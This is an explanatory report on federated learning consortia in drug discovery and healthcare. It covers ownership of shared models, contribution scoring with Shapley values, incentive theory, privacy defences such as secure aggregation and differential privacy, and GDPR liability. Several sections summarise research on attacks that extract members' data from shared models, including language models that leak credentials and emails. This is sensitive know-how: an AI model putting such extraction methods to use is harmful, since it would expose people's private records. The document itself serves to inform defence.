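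MELLODDY's companies shared only the common trunk, and each kept its output layers, or "head", private. Oldenhof and colleagues also describe an optional "catalogue" of shared tasks. Many companies buy the same standard safety tests from contract laboratories, and they could train the output layers for these tests together. Only companies that contributed to the shared tasks would receive those layers. Sharing a task reveals that a company uses the test, but this reveals little when the test is a standard safety test.

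The consortium agreement doesn't appear to be public, so it is unclear who legally owns MELLODDY's trunk. Outsiders received code, including a tool for making predictions with the project's models, but apparently not the trained models.

Biotech companies get access to TuneLab's models in exchange for data. Revvity Signals' *TuneLab-at-Revvity Federated Learning Program* (2026) sets out the terms for those that join through Revvity, a software supplier. A company must provide at least 1,000 experimental results a year, for example by putting 200 molecules through five tests each, and old results count. Lilly approves each applicant, which must sign a model-sharing agreement and hand over its experimental protocols. A contractor chosen by Lilly combines the model updates. In return, the biotech can run the models in its own part of Revvity's cloud. It gets a starter pack of "modeling tokens"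 free and can buy more.

Drug Discovery News' *Eli Lilly's AI platform could boost biotechs' productivity with a catch* reports that Lilly asks for no intellectual property in exchange for access to its models. But every participant's data strengthens those models, which could become the industry standard. Lilly values the data behind the original models at more than $1 billion, so 1,000 results a year seems like little for a small company to give in return. However, Lilly receives the improvements from every participant, while each biotech mainly cares about the few models it uses.

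Open release gives everyone the same access. FeTS, the brain-tumour project, published its model, so even hospitals that had contributed nothing could use it. Diamond Light Source has made the data and model from OpenBind free to researchers worldwide, although OpenBind is not federated. Open release suits projects that are publicly funded or motivated by scientific credit. It would have defeated the purpose of AISB, whose members wanted an advantage over companies that stayed out.

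| Rule | Background IP | Foreground IP | What outsiders get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights to all contributors (AISB) | Each company keeps its structures | Participating companies own the weights | Accuracy figures, and the original OpenFold3 |
| Shared trunk, private head (MELLODDY) | Each company keeps its data and the names of its tests | Each holds the trunk and its own head; ownership terms unpublished | Code |
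| Access in return for data (TuneLab) | Lilly keeps its data and the biotechs keep theirs | Improvements depend on an agreement that Lilly hasn't published | Nothing without Lilly's approval |
| Open release (FeTS, OpenBind) | FeTS hospitals keep their scans; OpenBind publishes its data | Everyone may use the model under its licence | The full model |

### Who owns an improvement?

Suppose a biotech's results improve one of Lilly's toxicity models, and Lilly then uses that model to choose a molecule that becomes a successful drug. The biotech still owns its results, but it is much less clear whether it has any claim on the improved model or the drug.

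Goodwin's *Proprietary Data and Specialist AI* (2026), an article by an American law firm, uses TuneLab as its example of a federated deal. It asks who owns the improvements that come from partners' data, and what rights a partner keeps if somebody can trace part of the model's behaviour back to that partner's data. It concludes that "there are no established answers" and that companies have to check how each contract handles these questions. Goodwin sells advice on such contracts, so it has a reason to stress the difficulty, but the scarcity of published terms supports its view.

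Goodwin adds that the most valuable property is often the drug candidates and targets that people find with the model. An agreement that covers only the weights would therefore leave out most of the money. A company that wants to claim a share would also have trouble proving its contribution if the consortium uses secure aggregation, which makes it hard to show whose update caused an improvement.

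Companies can avoid some of this uncertainty by naming the users in advance, which is easier for two companies to arrange than for ten. In 2025 Lilly and the biotech company insitro agreed to build models of how small molecules behave in the body. Goodwin, which advised insitro, announced that the models would be available to both companies and to their partners, including through TuneLab.

### What a member's data is worth

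A consortium that sells its model has to divide the money, and access rules don't help with that. The standard answer in game theory is the Shapley value. Imagine that the members join one at a time, and credit each with the value it adds on arrival. That depends on who is already there, so the Shapley value averages over every possible order of joining:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

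Here $\phi_i$ is member $i$'s share, $N$ is the full set of $n$ members, $S$ is any group that doesn't include $i$, and $v(S)$ is the value of the model that group $S$ could train. The fraction is the chance that exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$.

Suppose three hospitals, A, B and C, can build models alone or together. Alone, A's model is worth €6 million, B's is worth €4 million and C's is worth nothing. A and B together could make a model worth €12 million, A and C one worth €8 million, and B and C one worth €6 million. All three together could make one worth €15 million.

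| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| B, C, A | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| **Average** | **7.67** | **5.67** | **1.67** |

The shares add up to 15. C gets 1.67 even though its data are useless alone, because they improve the others' models. In this example, each hospital ends up 1.67 better off than it would be alone, because every pair gains exactly 2 by combining. If some pairs gained more than others, the hospitals' gains would not all be equal.

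The Shapley value divides the whole amount among the members. It gives nothing to a member that never adds anything and pays two members equally if they contribute equally to every group. Dividing the €15 million in proportion to what each model is worth alone would give €9 million to A, €6 million to B and nothing to C, so C would have no reason to join.

### Scoring ten companies

Working out the example requires the value of every group, which means training a model for each one. Three members form seven groups, counting single members, and ten members form 1,023. MELLODDY's final year of training cost about $5,400 per training plan, so scoring one plan exactly could cost up to about $5.6 million. Small groups need fewer computers, and if the cost were proportional to the number of companies, the total would be about half that. Scoring all 219 plans from that year could cost up to $1.2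 billion.

Researchers have found approximations that need less computation. A common one is to train a single model, keep every member's update from each round, and test the models that different combinations of updates would have produced. But this requires someone to see the separate updates, which secure aggregation is meant to prevent. Oldenhof and colleagues note that most existing scoring methods fail for this reason. They add that members could calculate their own scores, but the consortium would then need a way to check that they were honest.

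Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leave-One-Out*, worked on this problem. Under secure aggregation, hospital A knows the model before the round, the model after it, and its own update. It can therefore work out the value of four groups: nobody, itself alone, everyone, and everyone except itself. It can't work out the value of A with B, or A with C. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues compare three scores that use only the available values:

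- Leave-one-out measures how much worse the joint model would be without the member. A's score is 15 − 6 = 9.
- Fair-Private averages the leave-one-out score with the value of the member alone, then scales the results so that they add up to the total.
- Everybody-Else calculates each member's score entirely from figures that the other members report.

For the three hospitals, the scores come out like this:

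| Score | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 7.67 | 5.67 | 1.67 | 15 |
| Leave-one-out | 9 | 7 | 3 | 19 |
| Fair-Private | 7.76 | 5.69 | 1.55 | 15 |
| Everybody-Else | 5.66 | 5.16 | 4.18 | 15 |

Leave-one-out allocates €19 million when there is only €15 million to share. Fair-Private comes very close to the Shapley value here, but each hospital reports on itself and could exaggerate. Everybody-Else removes that incentive, but it gives C two and a half times its Shapley share, and a hospital can lower its rivals' scores by reporting false figures.

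Jaramillo Velez and colleagues tested the scores on four public image collections, which they divided among nine simulated members. They compared each score's ranking of the members with the true Shapley ranking, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Fair-Private and Everybody-Else scored between 0.83 and 0.98, and leave-one-out between 0.48 and 0.75. A good ranking is enough to spot a weak contributor, but dividing money also requires the right amounts. In the three-hospital example, Everybody-Else gets the ranking right but the amounts badly wrong.

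Contribution scores also depend on randomness in training and on the approximation method. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) cites evidence that members can manipulate their scores by tampering with their data. GTG-Shapley, a popular approximation, skips rounds in which the model barely improved, according to *On the Fragility of Contribution Score Computation in Federated Learning* (2025). It could therefore underpay a member whose data mattered most near the end of training, when improvements are small.

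The methods also need one agreed measure of value. MELLODDY had none, because each company judged the joint model on its own assays. AISB would be easier to score because its members share one task. Its five members can form 31 groups, and Apheris has already compared the joint model with the five single-company models. Training models for the other 25 groups would take up to 14 times as much computing as the original run, if each one trained for as long. That is a lot of computing to divide the credit among companies that had already agreed to equal access.

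### When joining lowers a member's error

Even without any money to divide, a member may ask whether the joint model is better for it than its own. Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, studied this with a simple case in which each hospital wants to estimate an average, such as the effect of a treatment on its own patients. If the hospitals combine their estimates in proportion to their data, the expected error for hospital $j$ is

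$$\text{error}_j = \frac{\mu_e}{N} + \sigma^2\,\frac{\sum_{i \neq j} n_i^2 + (N - n_j)^2}{N^2}$$

where $n_j$ is the number of records at hospital $j$, $N$ is the total, $\mu_e$ is the amount of random noise in a record, and $\sigma^2$ is how much the true averages differ between hospitals. Adding members shrinks the noise term. But it also pulls the estimate towards other hospitals' patients, which the last term measures.

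If the noise ($\mu_e$) is 10 and the difference between hospitals ($\sigma^2$) is 1, three hospitals with 5 records each have an error of 2 alone and 1.33 together, so all three join. With 25 records each, their error is 0.4 alone and 0.8 together, so none joins. Hospitals of equal size stop benefiting from joining once each has $\mu_e/\sigma^2$ records, which is 10 in this example.

With two hospitals of 5 records and one of 25, they disagree about whom to join:

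| Arrangement | Small hospital 1 | Small hospital 2 | Large hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| All separate | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.40 |
| The two small ones together | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.40 |
| Small hospital 2 with the large one | 2.00 | 1.72 | 0.39 |
| All three together | 1.55 | 1.55 | 0.41 |

The large hospital would most like to join one of the two small hospitals. But the small hospitals do better with each other, because the large one's patients would dominate the average. So the two small hospitals pair up and leave the large one out.

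Personalising the model changes the result. If each hospital can blend the joint model with its own in whatever proportion suits it, no hospital does better by leaving on its own, though a group of small hospitals may still do slightly better by leaving together. If each hospital can choose how much weight to give every other hospital's model, every hospital does best when all of them take part. But this requires access to the hospitals' separate models, which secure aggregation hides.

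The hospital results fit this fairly well. In Brazil, the gains went mainly to small hospitals. The two Nordic cancer registries saw no improvement on their own patients. When all six German radiology hospitals trained together, only a blended model ranked above the hospitals' own models.

MELLODDY's companies had far more data than any hospital, yet all ten gained. This is consistent with the theory because they had private heads. For each assay, they could also choose the best of the models they had trained alone or together, which Oldenhof and colleagues call model fusion. With that choice, a company risked little accuracy by joining.

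### When the other members are rivals

Donahue and Kleinberg assume that a member cares only about its own error. A company also has to worry about making its competitors' models better. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023), in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, analysed two firms in the same market that use their models to cut costs, such as two taxi companies that schedule drivers. If the firms compete by choosing how much to produce, firm 1 gains from sharing all its data when

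$$(2-\gamma)\,(c_1 - c_{\text{joint}}) > \gamma\,(c_2 - c_1)$$

Here $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the firms' costs per unit when each trains alone, $c_{\text{joint}}$ is their shared cost per unit after sharing, and $\gamma$ measures how similar their products are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The left side reflects firm 1's savings, and the right side reflects the cost lead it gives up.

Suppose firm 1 has 1,600 records and firm 2 has 900, and that the part of the cost that data can reduce is $1/\sqrt{n}$ for a firm with $n$ records. Alone, that part is 0.025 for firm 1 and 0.033 for firm 2. If they pool their 2,500 records, it is 0.020 for both. Firm 1 saves 0.005 but loses its 0.008 lead over firm 2, so it gains only if $\gamma$ is below 0.75. If firm 2 had just 136 records, $\gamma$ would have to be below about 0.03, and firm 1 would almost always refuse to pool. Firm 2 gains in both cases,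 whatever the value of $\gamma$.

Tsoy and Konstantinov also find that firms share more readily when the task is harder, because extra data then keep improving the model for longer. If firms can share part of their data, the smaller one shares all of it, while the larger one shares less as the gap between them grows.

Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*, propose a contract that would give the larger firm a reason to take part. They study firms that compete on the quality of their models, such as hotel recommendation sites. The firm with the most data receives everybody else's, and each smaller firm receives just enough to improve by the same percentage. If the largest firm's success rate rises from 80% to 88%, a 10% relative gain, a firm that started at 60% gets enough data to reach 66%. The firms' market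 shares stay in the same proportion to one another, and in the paper's model no firm benefits from understating how much data it has.

Under this contract, firms with equal amounts of data all receive the full model, which is close to what AISB does. A small company in a group of much larger ones would get a worse model than the others. None of the consortia covered here appears to limit small members like this, perhaps because ordinary federated training sends every member the joint model each round, so even the smallest has a nearly finished copy.

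The drug companies are rivals, but better toxicity predictions help them all avoid bad compounds without taking many customers from any of them, so $\gamma$ in the model is low. The AISB companies also made contributions of similar size, which favours sharing.

TuneLab looks like a harder case, because Tsoy and Konstantinov's result suggests that a much larger firm should limit what it shares with small competitors. Lilly does keep its data and decides who joins. It also competes little with most small biotechs and may later invest in them or license their drugs. A bank with strong fraud defences is in the larger firm's position, because it has a lead over competitors that it could lose.

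These fits are only suggestive. Nobody seems to have measured $\gamma$ for a real consortium, and assuming a low value can explain almost any consortium's success. Companies that decided against joining rarely publish their reasons. The theory also leaves out legal costs and data preparation, which slowed the hospitals more than rivalry did.

### Members that take more than they give

Sharing the model equally can tempt members to contribute as little as possible. Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, show that all but one member could end up contributing nothing. For example, ten hospitals might each have to pay staff to label scans. Working alone, the hospital with the lowest labelling costs would label 1,000, because the next scan would cost more than the extra accuracy is worth, and the others would label fewer. If all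 ten share one model, that hospital still labels 1,000, and the others label none because they already benefit from more scans than they would have paid for. The joint model is then no better than the one the first hospital would have built alone.

Karimireddy and colleagues' solution is to make the quality of each member's model depend on how much that member contributes. A hospital that labels no more scans than it would have done alone gets a model trained only on its own scans. For each extra scan it labels, it gets an improvement worth slightly more than the cost of labeling, until it qualifies for the full model. In an example where all members have the same costs, each contributes 1.5 to 3 times as much as it would alone, and everyone gets the full model.

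However, the members end up no better off than if they had worked alone. All the gain goes into collecting more data, which benefits the model's users. That might suit a government that pays for the project, but a hospital manager would want some of the gain. The scheme also assumes that every record is equally useful, that the organiser knows each member's costs, and that nobody submits fake data.

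Free-riding is probably less severe in existing consortia than in this model, because drug companies and hospitals collected most of their records for other reasons and pay mainly to clean and format them. Still, a company could hold back its most valuable structures without the other members knowing.

Consortia have some practical defences. TuneLab sets a minimum contribution, AISB gives the model only to participating companies, and MELLODDY's catalogue would have gone only to contributors. Members can also divide any profit from the model according to contribution. *Incentivizing Data Contribution in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Ke and colleagues, 2022) found in simulations that this draws more data from members with better data. Measuring contribution by leave-one-out tended to produce the most accurate model, even though it approximates the Shapley value poorly.

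A minimum number of records is easy to check, but members can easily cheat by duplicating data. *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026) describes a test in which one of five members copied a very small data set until it looked as large as the others'. A score calculated from the members' updates could detect this, while a score based on the amount of data can't. However, the update-based score was less reliable early in training and sometimes flagged an honest member.

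Hiding members' updates makes cheating easier. *Tokenized Reward Systems for Federated Learning* (2026) compares a system that reveals each member's score with a private version that reveals only whether the member passed a threshold. In the private version, a member that barely passes earns as much as one that sends an excellent update. Late in training, members that sent random noise often passed and earned the same reward as honest ones.

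## What can members learn about one another's data?

Consortia hide members' updates because open updates would reveal too much about their records, though hiding them makes cheating easier. Encryption can keep the orchestrator and the other members from seeing any single member's update. But every member receives the joint model and can sometimes work out from it that another member holds a particular record.

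### What an update gives away

In the first layer of a neural network, each weight connects one input to one unit of the layer. A single training record pushes that weight by an amount proportional to

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ij}} = x_i\,\delta_j$$

Here $L$ is the model's error, $w_{ij}$ is the weight from input $i$ to unit $j$, $x_i$ is the value of input $i$ in the record, and $\delta_j$ measures how the error changes with unit $j$. If $x_i$ is zero, the record doesn't change the weight. Anyone who sees which weights changed therefore learns which inputs were present.

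This matters for drug companies because their models usually represent a compound as a "fingerprint", a list of zeros and ones marking which small chemical fragments it contains. The fingerprints in *Collaborative Drug Discovery* (Pejo, Remeli and colleagues, 2022) had 32,000 positions, with fewer than 70 set to one on average. Few compounds share a pattern, so each leaves a distinctive trace.

Researchers worry mainly about three kinds of leak:

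- Membership inference is working out whether a given record was in the training data. A company could learn that a rival has tested a compound it is considering itself.
- Reconstruction recovers the record, such as a patient's scan or a sentence from an email.
- Property inference uncovers a general fact about a member's data that the model wasn't meant to predict, such as the age or sex of its patients.

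Membership inference can only confirm a guess, so a company couldn't use it to discover an unknown structure. But the company could test a long list of guesses.

### Attacking a copy of MELLODDY

Pejo and colleagues, who included researchers from MELLODDY, tested this on a simulated consortium. They divided a public database of compounds among ten imaginary companies, the smallest with 256 compounds and the largest with 68,359. They gave their highest severity rating to the risk that a rival identifies a compound, because it could expose which drugs a company is working on.

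Oldenhof and colleagues cite this analysis for the claim that membership inference is more than 90% accurate on a single company's update. The measured figures are lower, at 82.4% for the attack on the combined update of all ten companies and 62.0% for another attack on the output of the trained trunk. Guessing would score 50%.

The higher figure seems to come from a calculation in Pejo and colleagues' paper, which estimates the chance that at least one of the two attacks succeeds:

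$$1 - (1 - 0.82)(1 - 0.6) \approx 0.93$$

This calculation assumes that the attacks are independent and treats accuracy as if it were a probability of success. Two random guesses would score 75% by the same formula. Still, a single company's update blends fewer compounds than the combined one, so it is probably easier to attack, and the true figure for one company may be well above 82%.

The 82% also needs context because the attack produced many false positives. It never missed a compound that was in a training batch, but it wrongly flagged a compound in about 35% of the batches that didn't contain it. If a rival tested 100 compounds and only one was in the batch, it would get about 36 hits, 35 of them false. Watching more rounds should help rule out false hits, because a compound that is in the data keeps reappearing in training batches.

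### Adding up without looking

MELLODDY's main defence was secure aggregation. Suppose companies A, B and C want to add up their updates to one parameter, which are 5, 2 and −1. Each pair first agrees on a secret random number, called a mask: 10 for A and B, 4 for A and C, and 7 for B and C. One company in each pair adds the mask and the other subtracts it.

| Company | Update | Masks | What it sends |
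|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +10 +4 | 19 |
| B | 2 | −10 +7 | −1 |
| C | −1 | −4 −7 | −12 |
| **Total** | **6** | **0** | **6** |

The orchestrator receives 19, −1 and −12. The masks cancel when it adds these numbers, so it gets the right total, but it can't recover A's 5 from 19 without knowing A's masks. Real systems draw the masks from a very large range, so that the number a company sends is equally consistent with any possible update.

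These masks alone still let the orchestrator learn the total, so MELLODDY's companies also used a common mask, the secret number that hid the total from Owkin. If that mask is 8, the companies send 27, 7 and −4, and the orchestrator returns a total of 30. Each company then subtracts 8 for each of the three companies and gets the true total, 6.

The protection against other members is weaker. A knows the total and its own update, so it knows that B and C together contributed 1. If B shares its update with A, the two can work out C's. In general, all the members but one can work out the last one's update by pooling their own. In a consortium of two, each member can do this alone by subtracting its own update from the total. When Apheris announced AISB's first joint model, only AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson had signed up, so masks could not have hidden their updates from each other.

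The masks also don't prevent the 82% attack, which used only the combined update. A member of MELLODDY could use it to learn that one of the other nine companies had a compound, but not which one. A rival who already knows that only one of them works on that kind of chemistry may then be able to identify the company. The holder is also easier to identify if a company joins or leaves midway, so MELLODDY required all ten to take part in every round.

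### The price of noise

Differential privacy deals with what the masks leave exposed. It adds random noise during training, so that the finished model would be almost as likely to come out the same way if any one record had been missing. Formally, a training procedure $M$ is differentially private if, for any two data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one record and any set of outcomes $O$,

$$P(M(D) \in O) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(D') \in O) + \delta$$

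A smaller $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) means stronger privacy, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions.

Pejo and colleagues tried two main levels of noise. The lower level slightly improved the model by keeping it from fitting the training data too closely, but $\varepsilon$ was 184,365, which is too large to give any meaningful guarantee. Ten times as much noise brought $\varepsilon$ down to 7.3 but left the model useless. Even 7.3 is a loose guarantee, because an outcome could still be about 1,500 ($e^{7.3}$) times as likely with the record as without it. MELLODDY therefore rejected the method.

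The test favoured differential privacy in one respect, because the researchers pooled all the data and protected only single compounds. A company would also want to hide facts about its whole collection. *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026), a survey of collaborative learning, notes that researchers usually aim for this stronger protection when several parties train together. With ten companies, the noise must then hide the effect of removing an entire company.

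However, the test used 295,750 compounds, while MELLODDY had about 20 million. Noise reduces accuracy less when training averages over more records, so protecting single compounds might have had a smaller effect on accuracy in the real project. More compounds wouldn't help much with protecting a whole company, because training would then average over only ten companies.

Less demanding methods worked better in the simulation. One is thresholding, in which each company sends only changes above a minimum size. A single compound tends to cause only small changes, so this removes much of the compound's trace. Another is to send a random selection of the changes.

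| Method | Model accuracy | Attack on combined update | Attack on trained trunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 70.8% | 82.4% | 62.0% |
| Thresholding | 73.4% | 50.0% | 54.0% |
| Random 20% of changes | 54.3% | 50.0% | 60.4% |
| Random 80% of changes | 55.5% | 59.5% | 59.5% |

Thresholding, which drops small changes, saves no traffic when updates are masked, because a masked zero takes as much room as any other masked number. A trunk with 6,000 units would have 192 million parameters, and every company would still have to mask and send all of them in each round. MELLODDY instead had every company send the same randomly selected positions. Oldenhof and colleagues presumed that compressing updates would reduce accuracy only slightly. The simulation suggests a larger loss, although its trunk had only 40 units and some of the loss might disappear in a longer run.

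Larger training batches and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, also weakened the attack but slightly reduced accuracy. Unlike differential privacy, these methods offer no proven privacy guarantee, though they defeated two particular attacks on public data.

### Members who break the rules

MELLODDY's analysis assumed "honest but curious" members, who would follow the training procedure but might study whatever they received from it. Self-interest may deter a member from sabotaging the joint model, but a member may not need to damage the model to see its rivals' records.

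Rashid, Dasu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Privacy Leakage in Federated Language Models through Selective Weight Tampering*, tested how much of the others' sensitive data one participant could extract without help from the server. They fine-tuned language models on text that included details such as phone numbers and login credentials. A participant that followed the rules recovered up to 63% of the others' sensitive details. One that altered the few layers where such details leave the strongest trace recovered up to 71%.

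In this experiment, attackers who were curious but honest obtained all but eight percentage points of the leakage. These are the attackers' best results, on text that stands out from ordinary language, so the percentages don't carry over to a model like MELLODDY's, which generates no text.

Rashid and colleagues also found that versions of the model from the middle of training can leak more than the final one. A consortium can't easily withhold those versions, because each member needs the current model to train in the next round.

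Members' data is also at risk from a dishonest orchestrator. *Analysis of Privacy Leakage in Federated Large Language Models* (2024) found that an orchestrator can work out which records members hold by manipulating the weights its server sends out. MELLODDY used an outside audit and required three companies to review every code change, to catch this sort of tampering. Swift's bank trial ran the server's calculations inside sealed hardware, so members have to trust the operator somewhat less and the chip maker more.

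### Language models remember text

*Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that a joint model keeps more than general knowledge after many members' updates are averaged. Some engineers had hoped averaging would prevent this. Four simulated members fine-tuned language models on emails from Enron, a bankrupt energy company, for 60 rounds, using each email only once. One member then tried to recover the others' emails from the joint model.

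About 10% of the texts the model generated without a prompt were more than 90% similar to a training email. The researchers also gave the model the first 80% of an email and let it write the rest. In the last ten rounds, the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 2.0% of the emails almost perfectly, compared with 1.0% for a model with one billion. Average similarity also rose with each increase in model size.

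The parts of an email that a model completes correctly can be the sensitive ones, even when the success rate is only 2% and the attacker already has most of the email. The researchers checked the best 30% of the eight-billion-parameter model's completions by hand and found that it had correctly filled in 44 of 118 personal details, such as names and phone numbers. After three rounds of training, the figure was 14 of 84. The Enron emails have been public for about 20 years, so the models may have seen some of them before, but the leakage rose with training.

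Guo and colleagues also tested LoRA, the method that four American cancer centres are using to adapt Google's MedGemma. Small models trained with LoRA leaked little but didn't learn much either, while the largest began to leak soon after training started. Sending fewer parameters, as LoRA does, saves traffic but doesn't reliably protect patients' data. Differential privacy and limits on how far the model may move from its starting point also reduced leakage, but both made the model learn less from the data.

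The attacks are still improving. *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models* (2026) explains that older methods work poorly on models this large, and develops one designed for them. A consortium that tested its model two years ago may need to test it again.

### Attacking your own model

AISB attacks its own models to check whether they leak members' data. Apheris says its tests confirm that trained models do not leak sensitive information or let anyone reverse-engineer a company's data, but it doesn't appear to have published which attacks it tried or the results. It also says the five companies' updates were combined in a "privacy-preserving" way, without naming the method.

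The training schedule probably helped protect the compound structures. Updates of about 2 GB were too large to send over slow networks after every batch, so Apheris combined them only after ten training steps, each covering eight batches. Pejo and colleagues found that larger batches and more training between exchanges make a single compound harder to detect.

A test can only rule out the attacks that someone tried. MELLODDY's analysis concentrated on membership inference because it is the simplest attack, and the researchers reasoned that if it failed, attacks that recover more information would probably fail too. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) cites newer evidence that average membership scores can miss leaks concentrated in a few records, and it tests both membership inference and extraction on the same examples.

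Those few records may be the most important. *Publishing neural networks in drug discovery might compromise training data privacy* (2025) attacked models that predict the properties of molecules, using only the models' answers. It found significant risks in every data set and type of network it tested, and molecules from the rarer class, often the most valuable, were especially exposed. Nature Asia's *Privacy risks from medical AI models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for patients from under-represented groups, whom current risk assessments overlook. Neither study was specifically about federated training, but both are relevant to any model it produces. A useful test would report the risk to the worst-protected records as well as the average risk.

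European regulators have reached a similar position. In June 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, published *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* with Spain's data protection agency. EDPS (2025) warns organisations not to assume that updates or finished models are anonymous. They have to assess each case at the start of a project, and the assessment should cover the models that members exchange as well as the final one. Whether a model counts as personal data affects who is liable for it.

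According to the paper, reconstruction is likely to be difficult and to work for only a fraction of the data, and exchanging updates is less risky than exchanging the records. It recommends combining protections, including secure aggregation, sealed hardware and differential privacy, because none of them is a "silver bullet". The advice is good, but the paper doesn't represent an official policy position, so following it gives a consortium no legal guarantee.

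### Mathematics, contracts and trust

MELLODDY and AISB rely on a mixture of protections, and only some of them would hold against a determined member.

| Risk | Main protection | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator reads one company's update | Paired masks | Mathematics |
| The orchestrator reads the combined update | Common mask | Mathematics, as long as no member passes on the mask |
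| A member learns which company holds a record | Paired masks and fixed membership | Mathematics and contract |
| A member learns that somebody holds a record | Larger batches, fewer changes sent, attack tests | Experiments, which give no guarantee |
| Members combine their updates to expose another | A ban on doing so | Contract and trust |
| Somebody alters the code so that it leaks data | Outside audit and review by other members | Trust in the reviewers |
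| An outsider attacks the finished model | Limits on who receives it | Contract |

A contract can forbid members to attack the model, but the ban would be hard to enforce. Every member has a legitimate copy and can attack it on its own computers without leaving evidence for the others to find. The others would probably learn of an attack only if somebody told them or if the attacker acted on what it had discovered.

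MELLODDY's ten companies considered the remaining risk acceptable for their compounds. Each had agreed to the arrangement and could weigh the risk against the benefit of a better model. Hospitals face a harder decision, because the patients whose records might leak usually have no say in the agreement.

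## Who is liable when a shared model leaks data or causes harm?

Patients don't sign a consortium's agreement, but they may be able to sue if its model leaks their records or leads to the wrong treatment. Under EU data protection law, they can often claim the whole sum from any one of the members responsible, and that member then has to recover the others' shares. The rules on wrong predictions are harder to apply because they hold a manufacturer liable, and a model that several hospitals trained may not have an obvious manufacturer.

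*Technical and Legal Aspects of Federated Learning in Bioinformatics* (2025) notes that researchers rarely discuss the legal frameworks behind federated consortia. Much of the available guidance comes from regulators who advised projects in advance.

### Three kinds of loss

Suppose again that hospitals A, B and C train a stroke model together and C runs the server. Three things could go wrong, and a different person would have a claim in each case.

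| Loss | Example | Who could sue | Whom they could sue | Who finally pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leak | A uses the joint model to find out that a particular person was a patient at B | The patient | Any hospital partly responsible for the leak | The responsible hospitals, by their share of the blame |
| Wrong prediction | The model misses a stroke at B | The patient or family | B, and whoever counts as the model's manufacturer | Depends on the contract between them |
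| Defective contribution | A's mislabelled scans make the model worse | B and C | A, under the consortium agreement | A up to any agreed limit, and B and C for the rest |

One mistake can cause more than one of these losses. If A's bad labels cause the missed stroke, the family can sue B, and B may then try to recover the money from A.

### Why one hospital may owe the full sum

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), controllers decide why and how to use personal data, and processors handle data on a controller's behalf. Controllers that make these decisions together are joint controllers. Article 26 requires them to agree who is responsible for what and to make the main points of the agreement available to the people whose data they use. Regardless of its terms, those people can exercise their rights against any of the joint controllers.

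Under Article 82 of the GDPR, if several controllers or processors take part in the same use of data and share responsibility for the damage, each is liable to compensate for all of it. The one that pays can then recover the others' shares. A party is exempt if it proves that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage. A processor is liable only if it broke the GDPR's rules for processors or went against the controller's instructions.

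Suppose a leak costs B's patients €300,000 in total, and that A was 50% to blame, C 40% and B 10%. The patients sue only C, which has the most money. C pays them €300,000, then claims €150,000 from A and €30,000 from B, and bears the remaining €120,000 itself. If A has gone bankrupt, C bears €270,000.

This risk grows with the number of members. If ten hospitals each had a 1% chance per year of causing a €5 million leak, each would expect to lose €50,000 a year on its own. If patients always sued the same wealthy member, and it was always slightly at fault, that member would also expect to pay €450,000 a year for leaks caused mainly by the others. If it recovered 80% of that, its total expected loss would be €140,000, nearly three times what it would face alone. This is close to a worst case, because a member with good security can often show that it wasn't at fault at all.

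*Neither Consent nor Property* (2025), a paper on data law, argues that joint liability matters more for its effect on which data deals happen than for compensating victims. If that holds for consortia, holding each member liable for the full sum should make wealthy hospitals more careful about whom they admit, and might keep small clinics out. But without joint liability, a patient would have to work out which of ten hospitals caused a leak, using evidence that only the hospitals hold.

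Patients also have to prove that they suffered damage. In a 2023 case against the Austrian postal service, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that a breach of the GDPR does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation.

American patients are in a weaker position because HIPAA, the main federal health privacy law, gives them no right to sue. Regulators can penalise hospitals and the contractors that handle their data, but patients would have to rely mostly on state law.

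### The Swedish hospitals

Liability depends on who counts as a controller and whether the model contains personal data. In 2022, the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection (IMY) examined whether joint training discloses personal data, in a project with two health-care providers, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital. The providers wanted to train a model that predicts which heart failure patients will be readmitted within 30 days, and they tested the system without real patient data.

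IMY's *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* (2023) answers three questions that the authority and the providers chose together.

Swedish law apparently allows each health-care provider to train the model on its own patients' records, since providers may use patient data to improve the quality of their care. This rule is tied to a separate health-care act, and the 1990s documents explaining that act don't cover the development of AI tools. But IMY and the national health and welfare board both interpreted the rule as covering new technology.

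**Does the training disclose one provider's patient data to the other?** In this project, IMY couldn't rule out that the training gave the providers access to each other's patient data. Each provider would have the joint model and its own training data, which is enough to attempt membership inference or reconstruction. The providers estimated that an attack would take specialist knowledge, deliberate intent and a couple of weeks' work.

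IMY found no clear legal basis for that disclosure. It was uncertain whether the right to use records for quality work includes giving them to another provider. Swedish public bodies can request information from one another unless it is secret, as patient data generally is. IMY did not assess whether an exception to secrecy might apply.

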